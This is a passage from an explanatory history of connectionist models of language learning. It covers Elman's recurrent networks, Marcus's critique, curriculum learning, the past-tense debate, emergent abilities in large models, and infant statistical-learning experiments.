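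The next simulation used English words. A program generated 200 sentences from a vocabulary of 15 words, and Elman joined them into a string of 4,963 letters with no spaces, as in *manyyearsagoaboyandgirl*. After ten passes through the string, the network's prediction error peaked at the start of each word and fell as the word went on. Many different words can follow a given word, but a few letters are enough to identify a word in such a small vocabulary, so peaks in the error mark likely word boundaries.

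Rises in prediction error mark word boundaries imperfectly. The network had trouble with the *y* in "they", since "the" is also a word, and words that often occur together could look like one unit. Elman noted that young children make similar mistakes with stock phrases. He claimed only that the letter stream contains information about word boundaries and that a simple network can extract it. He did not offer the simulation as a model of how children learn words, because prediction is not a language learner's main goal, and children also use meaning and the situation. Later experiments found that infants can use similar statistics in speech.

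### Nouns and verbs without labels

The best-known simulation in the paper dealt with kinds of words. Elman generated 10,000 sentences of two or three words, such as "woman smash plate", from 29 nouns and verbs. Each word had its own input unit, so its code contained no information about its meaning or grammar. Elman joined the sentences into a stream of 27,354 words, with no breaks between sentences, and a network with 150 hidden units went through the stream six times.

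No network could predict the next word exactly, because "woman" might come before any of a dozen verbs. The network's error on the next word was 0.88, close to the 1.0 that a network would score by turning every output off. Elman therefore compared the network's outputs with how often each word actually followed each sentence beginning. The mean cosine between them was 0.916. (The cosine is 1 when two lists of numbers have the same proportions and 0 when no item has a positive value in both.) He measured this on the training sentences, so it shows how well the network had learned their statistics, but not how well it would handle new sentences.

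To see how the network had done this, Elman froze the connections, ran the stream through once more and averaged the hidden units' activity for each word. A clustering program, which groups the most similar patterns first, separated the verbs from the nouns. It divided the verbs into those that always take an object, those that never do and those that sometimes do. It divided the nouns into animate and inanimate, and the animate nouns into humans and animals. The inanimate nouns included groups for food and breakable things.

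The network recovered categories that Elman's sentence generator used. His small artificial language, in which dragons eat people and people eat sandwiches, was much more regular than real English. The simulation therefore shows that word order can carry information about grammatical categories and that prediction is enough to recover it. It doesn't show how much of that information is in the language children actually hear, which Chater and Redington's counts from real transcripts address more directly.

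Elman also reported a warning from a colleague, Tony Plate, that the averaged hidden states for words of the same kind would look alike even if the network had learned nothing. This is because the hidden state reflects the preceding words as well as the current one, and words of the same kind tend to follow similar words. To check, Elman clustered the hidden states for all the individual occurrences without averaging them, and no occurrence was grouped with those of a different word. An untrained network would have been a cleaner control, since hidden units carry some trace of earlier items even before training.

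The same problem affects the simulation's most quoted result. Elman invented a word, "zog", gave it a code new to the network, and replaced every "man" with it. With the connections still frozen, the hidden states for "zog" took the place of those for "man" in the tree. Elman compared this to a person guessing a new word's meaning from where it appears. But the network had learned nothing about "zog", so the preceding words must have determined its place in the tree. Elman reported only the clusters, not what the network predicted after "zog", so the result shows that the context implied a human noun, but not that the network could use the new word.

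Elman's network received no information about what the words referred to. James McClelland compared the task to learning a language by listening to the radio. Elman agreed and suggested that a fuller model would learn about the world and the words together.

### A test with exact rules

Elman's measures were graded, but Servan-Schreiber, Cleeremans and McClelland had already given the network a task with exact answers in *Learning Sequential Structure in Simple Recurrent Networks* (1988). They used a finite-state grammar, a small set of points joined by lettered arrows. A string is grammatical if its letters trace a route from start to finish. Each of the five letters appeared on two arrows, so the current letter alone did not determine which letters could follow.

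The researchers trained a network with only three hidden units on 60,000 strings of 3 to 30 letters. They then gave it 70,000 random strings, of which 0.3% were grammatical. It accepted every grammatical string and rejected all the others. It also predicted correctly through strings of more than 100 letters, far longer than any in its training. Its hidden states had come to correspond to the points on the map, though it had never been shown the map.

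The network learned to use context in stages. At first its predictions depended only on the current letter. Once each letter produced a stable hidden pattern, the copy of that pattern in the context units reliably indicated the previous letter, and the predictions began to depend on that letter too. Servan-Schreiber, Cleeremans and McClelland (1991), in *Graded State Machines*, tracked this process over 1,000 passes through a set of strings and found that the predictions drew on longer stretches of context as training continued.

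### Agreement across clauses

An English verb must agree with its subject even when a clause separates them. Linguists had used such sentences to argue that a learner needs abstract structure and not just word statistics. In *Distributed Representations, Simple Recurrent Networks, and Grammatical Structure*, Elman (1991) tested a network with 70 hidden units on sentences like "boys who Mary chases feed cats", built from a vocabulary of about two dozen items. Some verbs required an object, some could take one and some could not, and relative clauses could contain other relative clauses.

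The network failed when it trained on the full mixture of simple and complex sentences from the start. Elman then trained it in four phases, each with five passes through 10,000 sentences, and raised the share of complex sentences from zero to 25%, 50% and then 75%. This worked, and on new sentences from the same grammar, the mean cosine between the network's outputs and the true probabilities was 0.852. Elman published a separate paper on the order of training in 1993.

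After "boys who Mary chases", the network predicted a plural verb. (Elman wrote "singular", evidently by mistake, since the verb has to agree with "boys".) The nearest noun is the singular "Mary", so following the pattern of simple sentences would have wrongly produced a singular verb. "Chases" also normally needs an object after it, but here its object, "boys", has already appeared, and the network correctly predicted a verb next instead of a noun.

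To see how the network did this, Elman treated its 70 hidden activities as a position in a 70-dimensional space that changed with each word. He used principal component analysis to find the directions in which the positions varied most. Position along one direction varied with whether the main subject was singular or plural. He compared "boy who boys chase chases boy" with "boys who boys chase chase boy", neither of which had occurred in training. Their paths stayed apart through the identical words "who boys chase" and came together after the main verb, when the difference no longer mattered.

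Along other directions in the hidden state's space, a relative clause traced roughly the same path as a main clause, but shifted to one side, and a clause inside that clause was shifted further. The shift marked how deeply the current clause was nested. It became unreliable after about three levels, which most affected sentences with clauses nested in the middle. People struggle with those too, as in "the cat the dog the mouse saw chased ran away". A conventional grammar allows unlimited nesting, so it needs a separate explanation for why people can't handle it. In Elman's network, the limit came from the imprecision of the hidden state.

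In the 1991 paper, Elman also argued, as Prinz later did, that failed predictions give a child indirect evidence of error. He acknowledged that his simulations covered only a small part of English syntax and left out meaning, and that he had tested generalisation only in a limited way.

### How long the memory lasted

The training method does not directly teach the network to retain a word that will matter only later. Servan-Schreiber and colleagues showed the effect of this using strings whose final letter had to match the first, either *T* or *P*, and which had a stretch of the same small grammar in between. After 900,000 training strings, the network predicted the final letter correctly 75% of the time. It was wrong 6.3% of the time, and in the remaining cases it did not clearly favour either letter.

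The researchers then changed the training strings so that certain routes through the middle stretch were more likely after *T* and others after *P*, while the rules stayed the same. The first letter now helped to predict the letters in the middle, so the network learned to retain it. When they tested this network on the original strings, where the middle gave no clue to the first letter, it got every one right. They argued that real language resembles the altered training strings, because a single dog and a pack of dogs tend to chase different things.

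They also varied the size of the network, making this one of the closest things to a scaling experiment in the early literature. Networks with 7, 15, 30 or 120 hidden units had to remember a first letter across 2, 4, 6 or 12 identical letters. Larger networks learned faster, especially when the gap was long, but at every size training time grew exponentially with gap length. A reader looking for evidence about scale in 1991 would have concluded that larger networks help, but that long gaps also require a change to the input or the design.

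### What later language models kept and changed

The network that sorted nouns from verbs was tiny. Its layers of 31, 150 and 31 units, plus the 150 context units, give it this many adjustable connections:

$$31\times150+150\times150+150\times31=31{,}800$$

GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, has 175 billion parameters, about 5.5 million times as many as Elman's network. Elman's network was trained on about 164,000 words, counting repeats, while GPT-3 was trained on roughly 300 billion tokens. Even so, the smallest transformers in the 2020 scaling study had fewer parameters than Elman's network, leaving out those for the vocabulary, so his network was not too small for the scaling trend to apply.

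Later models still learn by predicting the next item and adjusting their connections by back-propagation. Elman's 1991 paper had already suggested the name "self-supervised learning", now the usual term for training in which the correct answers come from the data. Later models also kept distributed representations, in which each word is a pattern of activity across many units and each unit takes part in many patterns. In Elman's network the pattern for "boy" differed slightly from one sentence to another, as the patterns for words do in a transformer.

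The biggest change is in the memory. Elman's network had to compress everything it had read into a single hidden state. A transformer keeps a separate state for every token in its window and draws on them directly through a mechanism called attention. At each position, it calculates how relevant each earlier position is, then takes in a mix of their contents weighted by relevance. The error signal can travel back along the same links, so training can teach the network to keep information about a word that matters only much later. In a sense this brings back the fixed window that Elman rejected, and GPT-3's was 2,048 tokens long. But a transformer uses the same connection strengths at every position, so it doesn't have to relearn a pattern that appears in a new position.

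### Marcus's objection

Gary Marcus thought the networks of the 1990s lacked something that no amount of training would supply. In *Rethinking Eliminative Connectionism* (Marcus, 1998), he argued against the view that networks can replace mental rules and symbols altogether, not the view that they show how a brain might carry them out. People easily extend a rule to items they have never met. Someone who hears that "a rose is a rose" and "a tulip is a tulip" will finish "a blicket is a ..." with "blicket". Marcus trained a simple recurrent network with 40 hidden units on sentences of this form, and it did not predict "blicket". Sometimes it predicted "rose" or "tulip", and sometimes it predicted no particular word.

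A simpler case shows why. Marcus trained a network without context units to copy strings of ten binary digits, using only strings that ended in 0. When he then gave it ten 1s, it output nine 1s and a 0, whereas people copy the last 1 too. Changing the number of hidden units or layers made no difference.

The cause lies in the formula by which back-propagation changes the connection from unit $i$ to output unit $j$:

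$$\Delta w_{ij}=\eta\,a_i\,(t_j-y_j)\,y_j(1-y_j)$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, $a_i$ the activity of the sending unit, $t_j$ the correct output and $y_j$ the actual one. If the sending unit is always off, $a_i$ is zero and the connection never changes. The formula also includes no other output unit, so what nine outputs learn about copying does not transfer to the tenth. In training, the correct output for the tenth was always 0, so it learned to output 0. In the same way, the output unit for "blicket" had only learned to stay off, and training on another 999 flowers would not have changed that.

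Marcus called the range of input values a network was trained on its "training space". He accepted that these networks can generalise well within that space, but argued that they cannot extend such a rule beyond it. He also accepted that some networks could copy anything if their designers built in variables, which are slots that can hold any content. But he regarded those networks as implementations of symbol manipulation rather than alternatives to it.

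### The connectionist reply

At a conference the same year, Elman replied in *Generalization, simple recurrent networks, and the emergence of structure* that Marcus had confused failing to perceive something new with failing to use something familiar in a new way. Kittens raised without seeing horizontal stripes don't develop the brain cells that respond to them, which is a failure of perception rather than reasoning. Similarly, giving each word its own unit makes every new word a new perceptual dimension. Elman defended this coding as a convenience for the modeller, since it makes the outputs easy to read and the learning deliberately hard. Real words share sounds, and he had obtained similar noun and verb clusters with overlapping codes.

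Elman thought the use of familiar words in new positions was the more interesting problem, and he ran a new simulation of it. He trained a network on 1,000 sentences in which "boy" never appeared as an object, though words such as "girl" and "Sue" did. After 5,000 training steps the network still gave "boy" a low probability of following "the girl talks to". After 10,000 it predicted "boy" there, because "boy" had otherwise appeared in the same contexts as the other human nouns. With much more training the prediction faded again. Elman welcomed this, because some missing combinations are ones the language doesn't allow. English allows "she melted the ice" but not "she disappeared the ice", and a learner has to work that out from never hearing the second form.

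Marcus had seen the same retreat and considered it a fault. His network at first predicted both "Susan" and "Mary" after the new phrase "John blickets". After further training on "John blickets Susan" alone, it predicted "Mary" less strongly. No person would conclude from hearing about Susan that John can't blicket Mary. Elman was right that a learner must sometimes treat the absence of a sentence as evidence against it, but nothing in these networks distinguished the cases where that inference was justified.

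The comparison with the kittens doesn't account for every failure either. Marcus gave one network practice in copying all ten digits, so that none was unfamiliar, and then taught it to reverse strings that all ended in 0. It still failed on strings that ended in 1. By contrast, people who learn to turn "WXH" into "HXW" can reverse "SOC" at once, even though its letters are familiar but new to the task.

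Elman also trained 22 networks on sets of between 20 and 5,000 sentences, each for 80,000 steps. Networks trained on more sentences learned the grammar better, even though each sentence appeared less often. Performance improved even on words that occurred equally often in every set, because the network could draw on what it had learned about similar words. However, the gains tailed off quickly in a language with only 1,030 possible sentences.

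### Where the objection stands now

Current language models easily complete "a blicket is a ...", partly because their vocabularies include pieces of words, down to single characters or bytes. The network therefore receives a new word as a sequence of familiar parts. Elman had a similar idea in mind when he said that real words overlap.

Attention is the more important reason. In 2022 Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic described "induction heads", components of a transformer that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict the token that came after it. Given "a blicket is a", an induction head finds the earlier "a" and predicts "blicket". Induction heads work even on random sequences of tokens, where the usual patterns of language can't help.

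An operation that copies items regardless of their content is very close to what Marcus said the older networks lacked. He could fairly count the transformer as a design that supports symbol manipulation. But induction heads develop during training on next-token prediction; nobody programs them. In the terms of *Rethinking Innateness*, the architecture makes copying easy to learn, and experience supplies the rule. Marcus was right about simple recurrent networks, and his formula still holds. Some readers drew a stronger conclusion from it, that a network must start with explicit rules to extend a pattern to something new, and that conclusion has not held up.

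The original failure can still occur when a token has its own code but has had almost no training. In 2023 Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins found that some of OpenAI's models could not repeat "SolidGoldMagikarp", a Reddit username. One model answered "distribute" instead. The username had its own token but had apparently hardly ever appeared in the models' training text.

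## Simulations: how the order and amount of input changed what was learned

Elman's network for agreement across clauses learned its grammar only when the training sentences became harder in stages. Elman (1993) investigated why in *Learning and development in neural networks* and concluded that a young learner's limitations can help it learn.

### Starting small

Elman's artificial language contained sentences such as "dogs see boys who cats who Mary feeds chase". When the network trained on the full language from the start, it often matched the main verb to a subject many words earlier. But it got the agreement wrong inside a relative clause, even though the noun and verb there were next to each other, as in "the boys who the girl chase see the dog". Elman wrote that this failure recurred with different starting conditions, network layouts and learning settings.

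Elman found two training schedules that worked. In one, the sentences became more complex as training went on. In the other, the network received the full language throughout, but he wiped its context units every few words and lengthened the gap between wipes over time.

| Phase | Changing the sentences: share that were complex | Changing the memory: words between wipes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 3–4 |
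| 2 | 25% | 4–5 |
| 3 | 50% | 5–6 |
| 4 | 75% | 6–7 |
| 5 | 100% | no wiping |

Each phase used new sentences and lasted five passes, except the first phase with a short memory, which lasted 12. The network performed equally well after either schedule. Elman thought the growing memory was the better model of a child, since children hear complex sentences from the beginning but their memory and attention span increase with age.

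The short memory filters the input. The full language varies in four ways: the category of each word, whether it is singular or plural, what kind of object a verb takes, and how deeply a clause is nested. Simple sentences vary only in the first three, and their related words are close together. A network that can handle only short stretches therefore learns about nouns, verbs and number first, which narrows the search when it later processes longer sentences. A network that has to learn everything at once finds a compromise that works fairly often but mixes the four kinds of variation.

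The network then has trouble recovering, because back-propagation changes the connections in small steps and stores no past examples. Learning also slows as training proceeds, so the network is most flexible when it has seen the least data. The size of each change depends on $y(1-y)$, where $y$ is a unit's activity. This is 0.25 when the activity is 0.5, which is typical before training, but only about 0.01 when the activity is 0.99. A unit that is strongly on or off learns about 25 times more slowly from the same error, even if it is wrong.

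Starting with part of the data can also harm learning. If a network learning "A or B but not both" doesn't see the case where both are on until late in training, it usually learns plain "or" and cannot correct itself. Elman therefore advised choosing early examples that contain the distinctions needed to learn the later ones, rather than simply putting easy examples first.

A reader in 1993 could have drawn opposite lessons about scale from this paper. Elman observed that networks "thrive on training data" and may need a lot of it. But he also wrote that a more powerful network is not always better at learning something complex, because there may be many false solutions it could learn instead. This was a reason to be wary of training a large network on raw text.

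### The attempt to replicate it

In *Simple Recurrent Networks and Natural Language* (1997), Douglas Rohde and David Plaut, at Carnegie Mellon University, tried to reproduce Elman's result and got the opposite. They used a network of the same design and a similar grammar, but added restrictions based on meaning. In their language only dogs bark, and only people can walk something else, and it must be a dog. They made six versions of the language, which differed in whether they had such restrictions and in how often the restrictions applied between a noun and the relative clause describing it.

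In each version, some networks trained only on a corpus in which 75% of sentences were complex. Others started small, training first on corpora with 0%, 25% and then 50% complex sentences before moving to the 75% corpus. Each network made 26 passes in total. Rohde and Plaut trained 20 networks per condition, 240 in all, and compared the best 16 from each condition. Starting small never gave better results, and its disadvantage was greater when all the relative clauses had to fit their nouns than when none had to.

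They gave the same explanation as Servan-Schreiber and colleagues, that when the words in between are related to the noun, remembering the noun helps the network predict them. Simple recurrent networks also learn short-range patterns before long-range ones on their own, and starting with simple sentences lets them learn patterns that they then have to unlearn.

Rohde and Plaut did find one case where starting small helped. In that case, the training language had only complex sentences, and nothing in a relative clause depended on the main clause, not even agreement. The average error was 0.064 for networks that started small and 0.105 for the others. Rohde and Plaut regarded such a language as nothing like natural language.

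Several differences between the studies might explain the conflict. Rohde and Plaut report that Elman's initial connection strengths lay within 0.001 of zero, while theirs ranged from −1 to 1. With tiny strengths, every hidden unit starts at almost the same activity whatever the word, so the context units carry hardly any information and very little of the error signal reaches the earlier layers. Rohde and Plaut also replaced the squared error with the loss that today's language models train on. This removes the factor $y(1-y)$ from the error signal at the output units, as Elman had noted of a closely related measure.

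When Rohde and Plaut used settings close to Elman's, starting with the full language still gave a lower squared error, 0.088 against 0.107. But both figures were more than 20 times the 0.0042 they got with their own settings, so Elman's settings probably made the task look much harder than it was. According to *On the effect of curriculum learning with developmental data for grammar acquisition* (2023), Rohde and Plaut also suspected that earlier researchers had stopped training on complex sentences too soon. Neither explanation accounts for the success of Elman's staged training, which Rohde and Plaut could not reproduce.

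The 1997 paper did not test a growing memory. It argued that one was unlikely to help because Elman had found it less effective than staged sentences, but Elman had reported equally good results for both. The longer study, *Language acquisition in the absence of explicit negative evidence* (Rohde and Plaut, 1999), did test one. It concluded that neither simplified sentences nor a limited memory was necessary, and that both hindered learning as the language became more like English.

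### What large models do

Rohde and Plaut's result fits the later practice much better. Developers train large language models on a mixture of web pages, books and code that includes complex sentences, such as those with relative clauses, from the start. Some developers lengthen the model's memory in stages. Meta trained its 2024 model Llama 3 mostly with a context window of about 8,000 tokens, then extended it to about 128,000. But they do this mainly to save computation, and even the shorter window holds hundreds of sentences, so it doesn't filter out complex grammar.

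Elman's idea had more influence on a different line of AI research. In 2009 Yoshua Bengio and colleagues named training that moves from easier to harder examples "curriculum learning" and traced the idea to Elman's paper. They first trained a language model on text containing only the 5,000 most common words, then added 5,000 more words at a time. It initially performed worse than a model trained without a curriculum but ended up slightly better. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) also names Elman, with Rohde and Plaut, as a precursor, and describes a recent method that uses a curriculum to teach small language models to reason.

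Some tasks do seem to need a curriculum. In *Reinforcement Learning Neural Turing Machines*, Zaremba and Sutskever (2015) found that without one, their system could solve its tasks only for the shortest sequences. They also had to keep some of the hardest examples in the training mixture throughout. Rohde and Plaut had allowed for such cases, where a network must retain information across input that gives no cue to what it should remember.

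This is a documented link between developmental connectionism and machine learning, but it concerns the order of the data. It gave no reason to expect that a larger network trained on more text would become generally competent.

### The past-tense debate

The amount and mix of input were central to the best-known dispute about connectionism, over the English past tense. Young children often say "went" correctly, later say "goed" or "wented" as well, and eventually settle on "went". In the middle stage they also add "-ed" to invented verbs. The usual explanation was that they had discovered a rule and were applying it too widely.

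Rumelhart and McClelland, in *On Learning the Past Tenses of English Verbs* (1986), built a network that went through these stages without containing a rule. It represented the sound of a word by its overlapping groups of three speech sounds, described by features such as "vowel" or "made at the front of the mouth". The network had 460 input units for the verb, 460 output units for its past tense, and no hidden units. It learned with the old perceptron procedure.

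Rumelhart and McClelland first trained the network for ten passes on ten common verbs, eight of them irregular. They then added 410 verbs, 334 of them regular, and continued for 190 passes. Because most of the verbs were suddenly regular, the network began to regularise irregular verbs it had previously got right. By the end it made almost no errors on the 420 verbs.

In their reply, *On Language and Connectionism* (1988), Pinker and Prince pointed out that the errors began just as the share of regular verbs jumped from 20% to 80%, and argued that no such jump occurs in children's experience. Rumelhart and McClelland had conceded that their schedule exaggerated the abruptness. They defended it on the grounds that children's vocabularies grow explosively and that a child can learn the past tense only of verbs it already knows.

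Pinker and Prince also noted that the network failed on 24 of 72 regular verbs that were new to it. It gave no clear answer for six, including "jump" and "pump", and for others it produced forms such as "membled" for "mailed" and "typeded" for "typed". They blamed the lack of a variable that could stand for any verb stem, the same gap that Marcus later found in simple recurrent networks. A verb's sound also doesn't always determine its past tense. Hockey fans don't say that a player "high-stuck" an opponent, because the verb comes from the noun "stick", but the network had no access to that fact. Pinker and Prince proposed that people memorise irregular forms and use a rule for regular ones.

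Critics were right that this network did not master the past tense. The broader dispute lasted because the evidence from people was mixed. McClelland and Patterson argued in 2002 that if children learned a rule, they should start using it suddenly and apply it regardless of a verb's sound or meaning, whereas they acquire the regular past tense gradually and are influenced by both. After 25 years, Seidenberg and Plaut (2012) found it unclear who had won, though they thought the network's core ideas had spread widely in the study of language.

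The complaint about accuracy no longer applies to modern networks. In 2018 Christo Kirov and Ryan Cotterell trained a recurrent network that reads a verb one sound at a time and then produces its past tense the same way. It learned from about 4,000 English verbs and was right on about 99% of the regular verbs it had not seen. But in 2019 Maria Corkery and colleagues found that the past tenses it preferred for invented verbs varied from one training run to another. Even when they combined many runs, the preferences matched people's less well than an older rule-based model's did.

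In 2025 Valentin Hofmann and colleagues investigated what sort of knowledge a language model uses to form words. They gave GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, invented adjectives to turn into nouns with "-ity" or "-ness". They then compared its choices with the predictions of two other models, one that learns rules and one that compares each word with stored examples. Both predicted GPT-J's choices equally well where English is regular, but the model that uses stored examples did much better where English varies. GPT-J's behaviour also depended on how often particular words had appeared in its training text, even for regular patterns.

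These results support Rumelhart and McClelland's view that a network can inflect new words without a built-in rule. They do not show whether children learn in the same way.

### Critical mass

Kim Plunkett and Virginia Marchman tried to remove the sudden change in input that Pinker and Prince had criticised. In 1993 they trained a network with hidden units on artificial verbs modelled on English ones. They started with 20 verbs and added more a few at a time until there were 500.

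At first the network learned each verb separately and seldom applied the regular ending to a new one. Once it had learned roughly 50 verbs, it increasingly added the ending to new verbs, and sometimes to irregular verbs that it had previously got right. This is the critical mass effect, in which a learner's behaviour changes after its vocabulary passes a certain size.

The network moves from memorising to generalising because the verbs share connections. With only a few verbs, it can learn each one separately. But training on each additional regular verb changes many of the same connections in the same direction, while irregular verbs change them in different directions. Eventually the shared pattern is strong enough to determine the network's output for verbs it wasn't trained on. This requires no new mechanism, so such a change doesn't by itself show that a learner has two mechanisms.

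Marcus objected in 1995 that the network's errors began only after an abrupt change in the training schedule, even though the vocabulary grew slowly. The network also made other kinds of error more often than overregularisations, while children do the reverse. Plunkett and Marchman disputed his reading, but a network that simulates a gradual process should not depend on a sudden change in its training schedule.

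Marchman and Bates tested the idea in 1994 with data on 1,130 children aged 16 to 30 months. Parents had filled in a checklist of 680 words, including 103 verbs, marking the words and verb forms their child used. The number of verbs a child knew predicted correct irregular forms and errors like "goed" better than age did, and the relation was nonlinear. Errors were rare among children who knew few verbs and more common among those who knew many.

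Part of this relation is unavoidable, because a child who knows more verbs has more chances to get one wrong. In 1992 Marcus, Pinker and colleagues counted 11,521 irregular past tenses in transcripts of 83 children's speech and found a median error rate of only 2.5%. The error rate did not follow increases in the number or proportion of regular verbs, either in the children's vocabularies or in their parents' speech. This is strong evidence against a simple version of the critical mass account, in which a growing majority of regular verbs triggers the errors.

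The wider link between vocabulary and grammar has held up better. In 1997 Bates and Judith Goodman described a study of 27 children whose vocabulary at 20 months correlated at 0.70 to 0.84 with measures of their grammar at 28 months. General maturity might explain this, since a child who is ahead in one respect may be ahead in others. But in 2004 Marchman and colleagues found that, among 113 toddlers learning English and Spanish, grammar in each language was more closely related to vocabulary in that language than to vocabulary in the other. General maturity would not produce that pattern, although the results don't show a precise threshold.

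### Sudden abilities in large models

Bates and colleagues thought the mathematics of nonlinear systems could explain how small changes in quantity lead to outcomes that look discontinuous. AI researchers later made a similar observation about scale. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. On a set of arithmetic problems, for example, GPT-3's scores were close to zero at small sizes and rose sharply at 13 billion parameters. Wei and colleagues' definition of emergence, like the phrase that Kaplan and colleagues borrowed, goes back to Anderson's 1972 essay.

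Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that many of these jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. Suppose a model has to produce ten tokens, gets each one right with probability *p*, and receives credit only if all ten are right. If the tokens are independent, its score is $p^{10}$:

| Chance of getting each token right | Chance of getting all ten right |
|---|---|
| 60% | 0.6% |
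| 70% | 3% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |

The left column rises steadily, but the right column looks like an ability that appears suddenly. Schaeffer and colleagues found that more than 92% of the supposed emergent abilities in a large collection of tests appeared under only two scoring methods, one of which required an exact match. When they gave partial credit on arithmetic, GPT-3's improvement became smooth and easier to predict.

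The jump can still matter to someone who needs the whole answer to be right, but it no longer suggests that something inside the model has suddenly changed.

A milder version of the objection applies to critical mass. The tendency to add the regular ending could grow steadily for a long time before it was strong enough to produce a complete regular form, so counting only finished forms would exaggerate the turning point. However, scoring cannot explain why a learner that used to produce "went" starts to produce "goed", because its performance on that verb has got worse while its knowledge of other verbs has improved.

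Scoring does not account for every sudden change in language models either. In 2024 Zhengxiao Du and colleagues found that performance on several tests, even on continuous measures, stayed at chance until a model's loss fell below a certain value, and then improved. Angelica Chen and colleagues followed a single model through its training and saw a sharp drop in loss as its attention began to link grammatically related words. Its scores on grammar tests rose soon afterwards. Chen's result is more like a child's development than Wei's comparison of separate models of different sizes, because it follows one learner over time.

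The closest modern counterpart to critical mass comes from small networks that learn arithmetic. In 2023 Vikrant Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied networks that first memorise their training examples and much later learn to solve new ones. The researchers argued that each added example requires larger connection strengths to memorise, but not to solve with a general method. Because the training procedure penalises large strengths, it favours the general solution above a critical number of examples. To confirm this, they took a network that had already generalised and continued training it on a smaller set of examples, and it went back to memorising.

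Plunkett and Marchman's basic claim therefore holds for artificial networks. A single learning mechanism in such a network can move from memorising to generalising because the number of examples has grown. Their experiment gives much less reason to expect new abilities from larger networks, because they never changed the size of their network.

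## Experiments with infants: learning from the statistics of speech

The simulations showed that networks can learn from patterns in their input, but not that children do. Elman's network needed ten passes through a string of letters to find likely word boundaries. A baby hears each sentence once, at three or four syllables a second, and has a poor memory. Psychologists at the University of Rochester reported in *Statistical learning by 8-month-old infants* (Saffran, Aslin and Newport, 1996) that babies can nevertheless find words in unbroken speech after two minutes of listening. This gave the emergentists the evidence from children that they had lacked.

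### Two minutes of nonsense words

Speech has no reliable pauses between words, so a child who knows no words has to work out where they begin and end. One clue is that syllables within a word follow one another more predictably than syllables in neighbouring words. In "pretty baby", "ty" often comes after "pre", but many different syllables can come after "ty". The probability that a particular item comes next, given the current one, is called the transitional probability.

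Saffran and colleagues invented a language of four words, *tupiro*, *golabu*, *bidaku* and *padoti*. A speech synthesiser produced 45 copies of each in random order, in a monotone with no pauses or stress, and no word came twice in a row. *Da* therefore followed *bi* every time. After *bidaku*, any of the three other words could come next, and each did so about 15 times:

$$P(da\mid bi)=\frac{45}{45}=1,\qquad P(pa\mid ku)\approx\frac{15}{45}=\frac{1}{3}$$

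If words could have repeated, the second figure would have been 1/4. These probabilities were the only clue to the boundaries.

The researchers then measured how long each baby chose to listen to different strings. The baby sat on a parent's lap while a light blinked on one side of the booth. When the baby turned towards it, a three-syllable string repeated until the baby looked away for two seconds or had looked for 15 seconds. The parent listened to music through headphones to avoid influencing the baby. A consistent difference in listening time between two kinds of string means the baby can tell them apart.

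In the first experiment, 24 babies heard words from the language and "nonwords", which contained the same syllables in orders that had never occurred. They listened to the words for 7.97 seconds on average and to the nonwords for 8.85 seconds, presumably because the nonwords were new to them. This shows only that they remembered something about the order of the syllables.

In a harder second experiment, another 24 babies heard a similar language and had to distinguish its words from "part-words", which joined the end of one word to the beginning of the next. *Pigola*, for example, had occurred whenever *golatu* followed *daropi*. The babies had heard the part-words, but the transitional probability between the first two syllables was only 1/3. They listened to words for 6.77 seconds and to part-words for 7.60 seconds. In both experiments, half the babies learned a different language in which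 the words and the other test strings swapped roles, so a liking for particular sounds cannot explain the results.

But the words had also occurred more often than the part-words, about 45 times to 15. In 1998 the same researchers removed this difference. They played a three-minute stream in which two words occurred 90 times each and the other two 45 times each. The common words followed each other so often that part-words made from them also occurred 45 times. The babies then heard these part-words and the two rarer words. The two kinds had occurred equally often, but the transitional probability was 1 within the rarer words and 45/90, or 1/2, at the word boundary inside a part-word. The babies again listened longer to the part-words.

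This rules out a simple count of how often each string occurred. It shows that babies are sensitive to the statistics of speech, but it doesn't prove that they calculate probabilities. Also in 1998, Pierre Perruchet and Annie Vinter described a program that finds words by storing chunks of what it hears, without calculating any transitional probabilities. A chunk fades unless it recurs, and it also weakens when its syllables turn up in other combinations. The syllables of a chunk that crosses a word boundary also occur in the words on either side, so the chunk can end up weaker than a word that is no more frequent. A network like Elman's offers another explanation, since its prediction error would rise at word boundaries.

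### The claims made in 1996

Saffran and colleagues begin their abstract by saying that learners combine "experience-independent and experience-dependent mechanisms", and that language needs both. They thought their results might mean that some of early development reflects "innately biased statistical learning mechanisms rather than innate knowledge", and they left open whether the mechanism was specific to language. They mainly argued that theorists had underestimated infants' ability to learn, so it was too early to say how much of what infants know is inborn.

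The emergentists Bates and Elman (1996) drew a bolder conclusion in *Learning Rediscovered*, a commentary in the same issue of *Science*. They wrote that the result contradicted a widespread belief that humans do not use general statistical procedures to learn language. They argued that networks could already learn linguistic patterns from a large and imperfect sample, but that critics had replied that infants do not learn this way and lack the memory and attention for it. In their view, the new result answered this objection, because the infants had learned after only two minutes of listening.

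The experiment did not support so strong a claim, because it showed that infants can find four words in a simplified language, while the poverty-of-the-stimulus argument is mostly about grammar. The commentary also contains one of the clearest statements by emergentists about the amount of data. Bates and Elman say that language input looks impoverished only in short stretches of speech, and that its imperfections "wash out with a large enough sample". This anticipates part of the case for training on large amounts of text, but it concerns language rather than general competence and does not address larger networks. They also reject the blank slate, as *Rethinking Innateness* does, noting that small changes in a network's initial architecture can decide whether it learns a language at all.

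### How large the effect is

The differences of less than a second come from small groups of babies, so later attempts to repeat the finding are important. *Quantifying Infants' Statistical Word Segmentation* (Black and Bergmann, 2017) combined 68 results from 20 papers, with 1,454 infants in total. It expressed each result as an effect size, the difference in listening time divided by a measure of how much those times vary. Positive values mean infants listened longer to the nonwords or part-words.

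| Studies | Average effect size | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1996, words against nonwords | 0.40 | |
| 1996, words against part-words | 0.38 | |
| 17 close variants of the 1996 study | 0.21 | 0.02 to 0.40 |
| All 68 results | 0.09 | −0.02 to 0.19 |
| All results with synthetic speech | 0.23 | 0.11 to 0.35 |
| All results with natural speech | −0.05 | −0.2 to 0.06 |

The typical study tested 22 infants. A study of that size would detect an effect as large as the one found in 1996 only 42% of the time, and an effect of 0.21 only 16% of the time. Detecting the smaller effect 80% of the time would take about 180 infants. A single study of 22 infants is therefore weak evidence, whether or not it finds the effect.

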